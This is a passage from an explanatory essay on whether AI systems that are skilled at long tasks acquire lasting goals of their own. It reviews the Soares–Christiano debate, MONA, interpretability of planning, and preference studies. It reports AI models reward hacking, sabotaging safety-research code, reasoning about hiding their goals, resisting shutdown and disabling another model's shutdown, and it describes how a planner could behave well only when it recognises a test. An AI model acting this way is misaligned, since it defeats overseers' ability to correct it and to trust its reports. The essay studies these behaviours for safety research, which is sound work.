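The main drawback, which Christiano accepted, is that the agent may miss good plans whose value the overseer cannot see. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty producing it, because an overseer would not have seen its value. MONA can still do more than copy people, however. They prove that if the approval accurately reflects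 how well an expert would do from the next position onwards, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. Even so, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, when developers could still mostly detect and correct reward hacking.

MONA also doesn't determine what a trained system will pursue. Farquhar and colleagues warn that if developers give a model a character of its own, it may carry out multi-step schemes that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

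A follow-up tested what happens when the approval comes from an imperfect model. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took DeepMind's published results for the grid and added runs in which a trained classifier supplied the approval:

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
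| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat.

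## Whether skill at long tasks brings lasting goals

Bounded scores and approval-based training both assume that people can choose what a capable planner pursues. Soares doubts that this will remain true as planners get better at long tasks.

*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (Soares, 2023) responds to people who had noticed that language models don't seem to want much, and who asked when those predicting AI agents were going to change their minds. Soares pointed out that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects or writing a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing. He claimed that the two observations are "more-or-less the same fact". In his view, it would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising, if an AI became good at such tasks without coming to want more, in the behaviourist sense.

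### Thirty setbacks

The argument is about what happens when plans go wrong. Suppose the vaccine campaign meets 30 setbacks, and each time the planner has a 10% chance of drifting to some other aim. It then has about a 4% chance of finishing with its original aim, compared with 74% if the chance of drifting is 1%. So a planner that reliably finishes such campaigns must return to the same aim after nearly every setback, and this is what Soares means by wanting. He calls the point almost tautological.

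Soares adds a second claim, for which he admits to giving even less argument. A system has to pursue some target persistently to do well in training, but it need not be the target people trained it on. Humans evolved to want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and for a long time these wants led to many descendants. The invention of birth control showed that humans had never been aiming at descendants as such. Soares expects an AI's wants to be a similar mix of things that accompanied success in training. If people noticed this and tried to shut the AI down, they would be in its way, and it would be very good at removing obstacles.

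The first claim is close to a definition, so the argument for danger depends mostly on the second claim and on the step that treats an official like a broken truck. Steven Byrnes, who later reviewed the post, found the first claim important but not new. An investor may regret that AI can't yet build a company on its own, while a safety researcher is relieved that it doesn't pursue long-term goals on its own. Byrnes observed that both are describing the same fact, and that people are working hard to change it.

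But Byrnes denied that this proves disaster will follow. An AI could want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, and it could choose integrity when the two conflict. Its desire to finish the project could also take a form that never makes betrayal look attractive. Or people could stay involved instead of building AIs that carry out long projects alone. Byrnes voted against including the post in a collection of the best of 2023, partly because it discusses none of these possibilities.

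### Asking for Y instead of X

Paul Christiano replied in the comments that Soares had overstated the connection between managing long tasks and wanting things. He argued that AI systems were already managing longer and longer tasks, so if they still didn't seem to want things, people who had expected the two to arrive together should change their minds somewhat. He asked Soares to name a task that no AI would manage before it wanted things. Otherwise, he worried, Soares would still be making the same argument after AI had made research and development ten times faster. Christiano also doubted the example of foreshadowing, since a writer can first decide what will happen and then add the hints.

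His main objection was that a system can be good at answering "which action would maximize X?" without wanting X. The test is to ask it about Y. If it answers equally well, it may just have good methods for working out which actions lead to which results. In the notation of plan search, it returns

p*(g) = argmax U_g(M(p)), over all p in C,

where g is the goal named in the request. Changing g changes what the search pursues and leaves everything else as it was.

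Suppose the ministry cancels the campaign on day 12 and asks for the quickest way to send the trucks home. A planner that works as the formula describes would provide it. A planner that also had a lasting goal of getting villages vaccinated would have a reason to exaggerate how long the withdrawal would take. The two planners could have produced identical plans until day 12.

Christiano argued that if an AI wants things only in the sense that it proposes good strategies for whatever the prompt requests, people can control what it wants by changing the prompt. Arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants. He therefore accused the post of relying on two meanings of "want". Under the first, any system that completes a long task wanted to complete it, by definition. Under the second, the system has an aim that leads it to undermine tests and safety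 measures. Christiano called moving from the first meaning to the second "a sleight of hand".

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster then at OpenAI, defended Soares's use of the word "want". He agreed that an AI that wants whatever its prompt tells it to want would be very safe, but said that "it would still count as wanting things". He preferred to establish first that wanting goes with skill at long tasks, and then to argue about how transparent and controllable the wants of future systems would be, rather than settle that second question by definition.

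Kokotajlo seems right about the word "want", and Christiano seems right that if controllable wants count, Soares's first claim is not alarming by itself. The alarming conclusion also requires that by the time AI can do very long tasks, some of its wants will no longer come from the request. Christiano thought this could well happen, though for a different reason. He expected a system that earns high reward in many kinds of situations to be especially likely to want reward, or something that reliably accompanied reward in training. He linked this to general competence rather than the length of tasks, and thought that each newly trained model provides evidence about it.

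How far ahead an AI's wants reach also matters. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, imagined an AI working on a six-month project while a person rates each hour of its work by how much it seems to help. Such an AI may want to please the rater, or to take a good next step, without wanting anything six months away. Greenblatt compared it to a corporation, which can carry out long plans although many of its employees mainly want to satisfy a boss. Another commenter objected that the employees still want things. Greenblatt agreed, but said that these need not be long-run wants, and that the horizon seems to matter a lot for danger. He left open how much this kind of training would reduce performance. The same question later arose for MONA, which also rewards single steps.

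### Search as a subroutine

A person playing chess searches hard for winning moves, then stops when dinner is ready. The search is a subroutine that the rest of the person's mind starts and stops. In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?*, nostalgebraist (2022) objected that writing on AI risk usually also assumes a "wrapper", an outermost loop that has a fixed final goal and decides when to use each ability. Humans don't seem to have a wrapper, since they are often unsure what they value and sometimes change their minds after a conversation.

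A system that already has a wrapper would try to protect its goal from change, as Bostrom argued. That explains why such a goal would last, but not how the system would get it.

One commenter on Soares's post compared many human wants to a pie business, which opens when pies are profitable and closes when they aren't, without trying to keep itself going forever. Another replied that the business is only a means to money, status or supporting a family, and that those wants are persistent and self-protecting. This disagreement is hard to settle even about human wants. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post expected learning systems to have a range of goals that depend on the situation and shift as the systems encounter new situations. The same commenter thought that AI trained on complicated rewards would be morally uncertain by default, but that people would probably find it hard to change the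 mind of an AI much smarter than themselves.

Training might favour a wrapper because a system that always pursues a high score should beat one that pursues it only sometimes. But a clever system with some other fixed goal could score just as well as a means to that goal, so this argument doesn't let us predict what the fixed goal would be. It also doesn't show that training produces a wrapper rather than a collection of habits and skills that work well enough.

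Some evidence for the looser picture comes from a small network that steers a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found that the network pursued several goals depending on context. They also found 11 channels that tracked the cheese, and they could partly redirect the mouse to other squares by editing these channels.

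### What happens inside a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning alone, without a programmed search. They found that it solves more puzzles when it gets extra computing steps before it moves, and that it had learned to gain time in difficult positions by pacing in circles.

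A network could benefit from extra time without planning, so the internal evidence matters more. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found representations inside the network of where it would later move and push boxes. Editing these representations changed the network's moves accordingly. The plans appeared at about the same stage of training as the benefit from extra time, and the way the network built them resembled a search forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

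A later analysis, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), also found something like scoring, in which the strength of certain internal signals determines which branch of a plan the network keeps and when it backtracks. Unlike a textbook search program, the network considers each box separately.

These studies support the first part of Yudkowsky's argument by showing that training on results can produce search that nobody programmed. The network probably has a search criterion. But its plans are about the boxes in the current puzzle, and the findings don't suggest that it has an aim that continues into the next puzzle.

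There is less evidence for language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Before writing the second line, the model represented possible last words, such as "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". This shows that the model plans a few words ahead, but not that it compares the effects its words would have on a reader.

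### How training could add a lasting end

Suppose a mouse trains in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the same corner. "Find the cheese" and "go to the corner" then earn almost the same score, so training may teach either. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary training in mazes like these can produce a mouse that runs to the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. Methods that focus on the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible result did better, though not in every case. The mouse that runs to the corner is a small-scale example of Soares's second claim because it skilfully pursues the wrong target, but it stops pursuing that target when the maze ends.

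Training on the results of long tasks could have a broader effect. If reward depends only on how a task ends, training reinforces whatever helped the system reach that result, including persistence and getting around obstacles. If thousands of different tasks all reward satisfying an automatic grader, a general aim of satisfying graders would work for all of them. Christiano expected something close to this.

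In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real coding environments where the cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When asked a simple question about its goals, it reasoned about hiding them from its developers in about half its responses. The model still learned to cheat when the training prompts said that cheating was acceptable, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

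The change carried over from one task to another, as a lasting goal would. However, the experiment doesn't establish that a single outcome represented in the model caused the change, and the programming tasks were much shorter than a six-month project. The effect of the prompts suggests another explanation. A model that cheats despite instructions not to may learn to act like characters in its training text who would do the same.

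Drexler concedes in his 2025 essay that AI systems can acquire goals through imitation, which he calls "the mimicry channel". Language models learn to model people who value their own survival, pursue power and resources, and work towards long-term objectives, and the models can reproduce these patterns when the context calls for them. Drexler thinks the patterns are easier to change than an animal's drive to survive, because they depend on context and don't organize everything else the system does. He adds that robots increasingly learn from human demonstrations too, though usually of short, narrow tasks.

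In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and varied how much of the training text described AI systems behaving well or badly. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose harmful options more often, while extra documents about well-behaved AI lowered the rate of harmful choices from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these differences but did not remove them.

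The result fits Drexler's view that developers can change what models pick up by imitation. It fits less well with his claim about defaults, because ordinary text already describes many ambitious people and rebellious machines. But the study measured answers to questions about imagined situations, and a model can give a power-seeking answer without pursuing power from one task to the next.

### Mathematics without goals about the world

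In a 2021 conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether his view ruled out an AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Ngo imagined training one AI to set theorems and another to prove them. He thought that, by default, the prover could become far better than any human without having goals about real-world outcomes. He took the language model GPT-3 as some evidence for this, because it could do various reasoning tasks without being much of an agent. He said he would have been significantly less optimistic if language models had needed training in complex environments before they could reason.

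Yudkowsky replied that his view ruled out very little. But he thought Ngo underestimated how much proving theorems has in common with other thinking, including the kind needed to manipulate people. He allowed that "a shallow mind" might prove the ABC Conjecture, a problem in number theory, if the proof was only mildly beyond human reach. Such a mind would rely on a huge store of memorized patterns and a very deep search. He thought an AI trained only on subjects like mathematics would probably not destroy the world if its general level was that of a "village idiot", but he was more concerned about one at Einstein's level. Ngo answered that he had in mind an AI that understood mathematics more deeply than humans do.

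AI systems have since done a great deal of mathematics. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry, according to Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026). Several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), and around the same time AI agents settled more than a dozen open questions with formally verified proofs or counterexamples.

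On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that it runs to 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. Typing it at one line a second without a break would take more than six months, so it also resembles the large engineering projects on Soares's list of things AI couldn't do.

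The result favours Ngo on the point he cared about most. He guessed that proving the Riemann hypothesis would not require an AI to seek power, and nothing in the accounts of the proof suggests that Claude sought power or resources to find it. Mathematicians had failed to solve the problem for 167 years, so it was more than mildly out of reach. Yudkowsky could reply that Claude is still shallow in his sense, with an enormous memory and a deep search, or that its abilities are deeper but not yet dangerous. He ruled out so little that the proof contradicts no firm prediction of his, but for the same reason, success in mathematics could hardly have counted against his view.

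Ngo's prover, however, was trained only to prove theorems, while Claude is a general language model. Claude also writes programs, and in the security tests described earlier, Claude models broke into real computers. One would expect this from Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars. The training also differs from the kind that made Ngo optimistic. In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, Jacob Hilton attributes much of the recent progress to reinforcement learning on a large amount of mathematics. Solving mathematics problems differs from acting in a complex environment, but developers now train models on both.

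Hilton also gives a reason not to generalize from mathematics to other long tasks. A program can easily check answers in mathematics, as it can in board games and video games, and reaching superhuman performance in such domains has historically taken relatively little research. Easy checking probably also makes mathematics safer. A program can check whether 17 million lines prove the theorem without anyone reading them, and a prover can't make an invalid step valid by persuading a reader. The vaccine ministry has no program that can check a campaign plan in this way.

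People also supplied the aim. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the work. He began in an easier setting, then moved to one where he might be able to combine two ideas, and he says that Claude made a key suggestion near the end. Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* reports that an earlier attempt began when a team at Anthropic prompted Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem. Alpöge and Claude together wanted the proof in the behaviourist sense, much as the ministry and its planner together might want 97 vaccinated villages. This fits Soares's first claim well, but it also fits Christiano's reply, since Claude's part in the pursuit began with a request.

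The proof can't show whether Claude had any goal that didn't come from the request. Either a model with no lasting goal or one with a lasting goal that good mathematics happened to serve could have helped find the proof. To tell them apart, someone would have to withdraw the request halfway through, or make a request that conflicted with the suspected goal, and watch what the model did next.

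## What behaviour could reveal preferences about the world

If a planner has a lasting goal of its own, its response to a request that conflicts with that goal should reveal it. Soares expects planners that are good enough at long campaigns to have such goals and to act on them. Drexler expects a planner trained on bounded tasks to have no such goal, however well it plans.

Comparing planners is more informative than testing a single one, which can't settle the disagreement between Soares and Drexler. If a single planner showed no lasting goals, Soares could reply that it wasn't capable enough. If it did show them, that would be consistent with Drexler's view, since he accepts that some kinds of training produce lasting goals. A comparison would favour Soares if more skilled planners showed more signs of lasting goals however developers trained them, and Drexler if equally skilled planners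 differed greatly in those signs depending on their training.

### Four tests for the vaccine planner

| What the testers change | Planner that scores only the request | Planner that also has a lasting goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for fewer villages instead of more | Reverses its choice | May choose the same plan both times |
| Change a fact that can't affect the count by day 30 | Returns the same plan | Changes the plan if the fact matters to its goal |
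| Offer 15 more villages after day 30 in exchange for 4 now | Declines | Accepts if its goal covers later villages |
| Make the official more reluctant, when adoption doesn't affect the score | Words the plan the same way | Argues harder |

For the reversed request, suppose plan A keeps the planner's computer on and reaches 91 villages, while plan B switches it off and reaches 90. Let U be the number of villages and W anything else that the planner scores. If it picks A both when asked for more villages and when asked for fewer, then

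U(A) + W(A) > U(B) + W(B) and −U(A) + W(A) > −U(B) + W(B).

Adding the two inequalities gives W(A) > W(B), so something besides the request favours A. The second inequality also shows that this factor is worth more than one village. It might be trivial, such as a habit of picking whichever plan comes first, so the testers should swap the order of the plans and try many pairs.

Comparing whole plans for opposite tasks is less reliable. A plan to deliver vaccine and a plan to recall a faulty batch both need trucks and fuel, so they will share steps even if the planner has no lasting goal. A step suggests a lasting goal when it lowers the plan's score on the task at hand.

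Tests that change outside facts have a similar difficulty. The testers might tell the planner that the ministry will replace it next year, or that measles has broken out across the border. But an outbreak could close a road, which would give even a planner that cares only about the count by day 30 a reason to change its routes.

For gains after day 30, the testers can vary how many villages the planner must give up now to get them. A planner that gives up one village now for 15 later, but won't give up two, values the 15 later villages at between one and two present ones. An offer that requires giving up nothing reveals little, because a planner with no interest in later villages might also accept it.

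The last test scores every plan as if it had been adopted. A planner that learned from persuasive human writing may slant all its documents out of habit, so slanting would suggest a preference about the world only if the planner does it more when the official is reluctant.

A planner could pass all four tests and still return the plan that cuts off the clinics' power, because the tests check only for goals beyond the request.

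### Agents and devices

Some researchers have proposed general criteria for recognizing goals in any system's behaviour. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description. A device turns inputs into outputs by a rule, while an agent chooses outputs that serve a goal. If both descriptions are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D),

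where G is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over the possible agents, and D is the same average over the possible devices.

One test compared the device and agent descriptions of a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle moved in circles for 25 steps, the device description came out more than 200 million times as likely as the agent description. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent description came out about 900 times as likely as the device description. The agent description was also more likely when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. The same was true when the triangle turned from one balloon to another halfway, provided the calculation allowed for changes of goal.

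Over hundreds of campaigns, "it maximizes the villages reached" would predict the vaccine planner's routes much better than a short list of rules, so the planner would count as an agent. But a planner that pursues whatever each request names would also count as an agent, one whose goal changes often. The criterion also doesn't require search. One of AlphaGo's networks plays Go well without searching ahead, and Orseau and colleagues point out that "it wants to win" describes the network far more simply than a list of its parameters.

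### Whether a system would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that observing what a system does is not enough to show that it is an agent. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is very good at stopping water, but nobody would call it an agent. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently, whereas the rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

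In their main example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It slips in the wrong direction 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the experimenters then put the cheese on the left 90% of the time and let the mouse learn this, a mouse that is trying to get the cheese will start choosing left.

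A thermostat fails this test because, if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, it would still switch the heater on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They also count the process that trains a network by reinforcement learning as an agent, but usually not the finished network, which no longer adapts.

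The vaccine planner passes the test because it can update its world model. If the ministry tells it that villages refuse deliveries after dark, it will schedule deliveries earlier. It is therefore an agent with respect to the villages in its model.

The same method can separate means from ends. Suppose a clerk becomes able to revise the routes as well as the planner can, so that switching off the planner's computer no longer reduces the number of villages reached. A planner that kept the computer on only to reach more villages now has no reason to keep it on. If it still chooses to reach one fewer village to keep the computer on, it values keeping it on for some other reason.

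Kenton and colleagues also show that it can be hard to remove an incentive to influence people. Earlier researchers had proposed that an online content recommender should maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. But developers often build such a model from data on past users. If recommendations begin to affect people differently, the new data change the predictions and therefore the recommendations, so the system still adapts to its influence on people. A planner scored by predicted approval could have the same problem if the predictions were based on data from officials who had read its slanted documents.

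### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number. They measure how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a utility function U than by guessing at random:

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π[ Σ ( log π′(D | x) − log(1/n) ) ].

Here π is the system's actual behaviour, D is a decision made after observing x, n is the number of options, and the sum runs over all decisions. The maximum is over model agents π′ that pursue U with different degrees of success and are otherwise as random as possible. MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness", where entropy is a measure of randomness.

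A mouse that can go in two directions and always goes toward the cheese scores log 2, or about 0.69. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. A vaccine planner that always picks the best of three plans scores log 3, or about 1.10, for each choice. It would get the same score if it always picked the worst plan, since its choices would be just as predictable.

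This measure can quantify the effect of reversing the request. Suppose a planner chooses between two plans, and the ministry asks for more villages half the time and fewer the other half. If the planner obeys, it scores zero for a utility function that depends only on villages, and it reaches the maximum score only when the utility function also includes the request. If it scored clearly above zero for keeping the computer on across both kinds of request, that would suggest the kind of preference the testers are looking for, one that remains when the request is reversed.

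MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system's score is zero for anything it cannot affect. If nobody reads the planner's documents, the planner therefore scores zero for the number of villages actually reached, however strong its search is. To measure what the search is aimed at, the testers would have to use the number of villages the plan would reach if the ministry adopted it.

Another theorem helps test whether the planner pursues gains after day 30. If decisions can affect a later outcome only through some earlier state, the system must appear at least as goal-directed toward the earlier state as toward the later outcome. In the paper's words, a system that is goal-directed about next week "must also be goal-directed with respect to tomorrow." So the ministry can look for plans about next year without waiting a year. It can take plans that reach equally many villages by day 30 and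 check whether the planner favours those that leave it with more trucks.

The score depends heavily on what the testers measure. Any deterministic system gets the maximum score if the goal being tested is to produce exactly the outputs it produces, much as Shah's construction fits any behaviour. A planner could also score low because it pursues something the testers didn't think to include. MacDermott and colleagues therefore don't treat a low score as evidence that a system has no goal.

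### How hard language models try

A system may also fail to pursue a goal because it lacks the ability. To allow for this, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve by using its abilities fully:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result).

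In one task, the model builds the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, though each measurement has some error. A tower of two random blocks averages 15 centimetres. If a model measures well enough to average 17 but only reaches 16, it scores 0.5, because it achieved half of the possible gain over random choice.

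Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from three companies, and most were not fully goal-directed. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not nearly enough. The models dated from early 2025, and the study measured only their pursuit of the requested goal. A shortfall might reflect little effort or another aim that training had added, such as keeping answers short.

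*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combined behavioural tests with probes of an agent's internal activity. The agent coped well with changes that left its task equally difficult, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected its behaviour.

### What language models choose

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences that nobody had requested. They gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to say which they preferred. The researchers then fitted a utility to each outcome, with mean μ and variance σ², so that

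P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) ),

where Φ turns the gap between the means into a probability, with a gap of zero giving 50%.

Larger models fitted the formula better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed the kind of cycle a money pump exploits. When these models answered open questions, they named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Some preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were also more opposed to futures in which their own preferences had changed, although Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

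The finding about human lives depends on the format of the question. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave GPT-4o a scale with no neutral point, and it again favoured some countries. When they added a neutral point, it chose "no preference" for every pair of the 11 countries. Neither format is obviously right. Without a neutral point, a model with no preference still has to break ties, and it may do so consistently. But a model that has learned to call all lives equal might choose the neutral answer regardless of how it would act elsewhere.

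Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used some of the same outcomes in a harder test. A model that prefers A to B should still prefer A after someone improves it. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A set of seven passed if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one:

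| Model | Passed without reasoning first | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

This test is strict because a drop from 50% to 48% at one step is enough to fail. Still, the results weaken the claim that coherence grows with scale, since the largest model did worse than the middle one. The effect of reasoning suggests that models partly work out their preferences while answering. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that choices may also be inconsistent because a single model switches between several rankings.

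### From choices to effort

A preference that appears only in questionnaires is not much like a goal. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They fitted utilities for seven models, which predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures. The prompt said that if the model's work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

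Judges who couldn't see which outcome the models were working for preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Direct appeals to make an effort produced the preferred work 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better.

This comes close to the test in which the gains arrive after the episode, since the sponsor pays only once the work is finished. The result supports Drexler's view that choosing between described outcomes is different from pursuing them. But a model with strong preferences would show the same result if it doubted that the sponsor existed.

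One of their comparisons suggests otherwise. When success would fund something harmful, judges preferred the model's work to work done with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. A consequence outside the task therefore changed the result. This could reflect a preference about the harm, or a learned reluctance triggered by words about harm.

*Value Leakage* (2026) also found an effect on behaviour. When a task led to a donation, how long models persisted depended on who would receive the money. A model might stop sooner for a cause it dislikes without writing any worse, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

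In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models tended to prefer technical work to real estate work, and explaining concepts to giving relationship advice. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, and the training objectives did not explain many of these preferences. This fits Soares's expectation that training produces wants its designers didn't choose. However, these are mostly preferences about what the model itself does, and a model can have those without preferring any state of the world beyond its own activity.

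### Interference with shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behaviour, reported that some models had interfered with a shutdown mechanism. The models were working through simple problems when they were told that continuing would trigger a shutdown. According to *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. When Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown, three OpenAI models still sometimes interfered, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied.

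The initial result could mean that the model valued its own continued operation, or that it treated the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing the problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* supports the second explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers read the model's reasoning and found that it was making a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they stated clearly that complying with shutdown came first, the model stopped resisting.

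Palisade's researchers replied that ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. They tried an instruction that put shutdown above "literally any other instruction", according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Resistance mostly fell, but Grok 4's rose from 93% to 97%. Their larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 models and found large differences between them. It also found more disobedience when the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for 12 of the 13 models may count as evidence against widespread resistance.

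Clearer instructions can't fully separate the two explanations, because a model that valued its survival might also obey a sufficiently firm order. Varying how much the shutdown interferes with the task would help more, as with the clerk. If models stop resisting once the problems are finished, or once another program is ready to finish them, they were protecting the task. If they keep resisting, that would suggest they were protecting themselves.

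Even if the models were only trying to finish the task, they treated an off-switch like any other obstacle, which supports part of Yudkowsky's argument. The result also supports Drexler, since changing the wording was enough to stop the behaviour in Gemini.

One experiment is harder to explain either way. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model it had a good history with. The prompts did not stress completing a goal, and Google DeepMind had found that without such language, models hardly ever schemed to preserve themselves. Gemini was protecting another model rather than itself, and the article doesn't suggest that this helped with an assigned task. Gemini may have been imitating the loyalty in stories about people, which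 would fit Drexler's account of how models pick up goals by imitation.

### Why behaviour can't settle it alone

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour alone doesn't determine a system's preferences, because an observer also has to infer how well the system acts on them. Suppose the vaccine planner always returns the plan that reaches the most villages. It might want villages vaccinated and plan perfectly, want them unvaccinated and always choose the worst plan for that purpose, or have no preferences and follow a fixed rule. All three explanations predict the same plans in every possible situation, so further tests of behaviour can't distinguish them.

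Armstrong and Mindermann proved that observers can't, in general, identify a system's preferences by choosing the simplest explanation of its behaviour, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one. Observers need further assumptions, for example that the system is reasonably competent. People routinely make such assumptions about one another, but it is less clear which ones suit a language model. Looking inside the system can help. The designers of an ordinary planner can point to the objective in its code, but researchers studying a trained network first have to find something that functions as an objective.

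All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so the choice between them matters less for predicting what the planner will do. In practice, though, testers see only some situations, and a capable planner might recognize which of them are tests. Suppose a planner with a lasting goal recognizes 95% of tests and behaves well in those. It will misbehave in about 10 of 200 tests, but at every similar opportunity in real use. A planner that scores plans only on the current request gains nothing by behaving differently in tests. Tests are therefore least reliable for planners with lasting goals, which most need testing. Mixing tests into ordinary work makes them harder to recognize, but the planner's actions may then affect real trucks and villages.

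Models also sometimes mistake a real situation for a test, as when Claude models took a real network for a simulation. Their behaviour may then cause real harm while revealing little about how they would act if they knew the stakes.

### The model or the whole system

Whether a system seems to have preferences about the world can also depend on which parts testers count as the system. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a learning program in which a critic predicts how much reward each action will earn and an actor takes the action that the critic rates highest. The program as a whole is trying to change the world to get reward, but neither part seems to be doing so on its own, because the critic is only trying to predict accurately and the actor is only following the critic's ratings.

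For language models, the surroundings include the instructions, the tools and any notes that one run leaves for the next. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that the deployment setting changes the preferences researchers measure in a model. A test on the model alone may therefore not predict what the deployed system will do, and a goal that appears in the deployed system may disappear when the model is used elsewhere.

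In the vaccine campaign, a single run of the planner might leave out the workshop, whose benefits come after day 30. If the ministry runs the planner every evening with a program that scores progress over five years, the combined system will build the workshop. To find out where the longer aim comes from, the ministry could keep the program and the notes but replace the model. If the new model also builds the workshop, the aim came from the setup. The ministry could also keep the original model, erase the notes and ask it to schedule school repairs. If it still sent the builders through unvaccinated villages even though this was worse for the schools, the aim would have come from the model.
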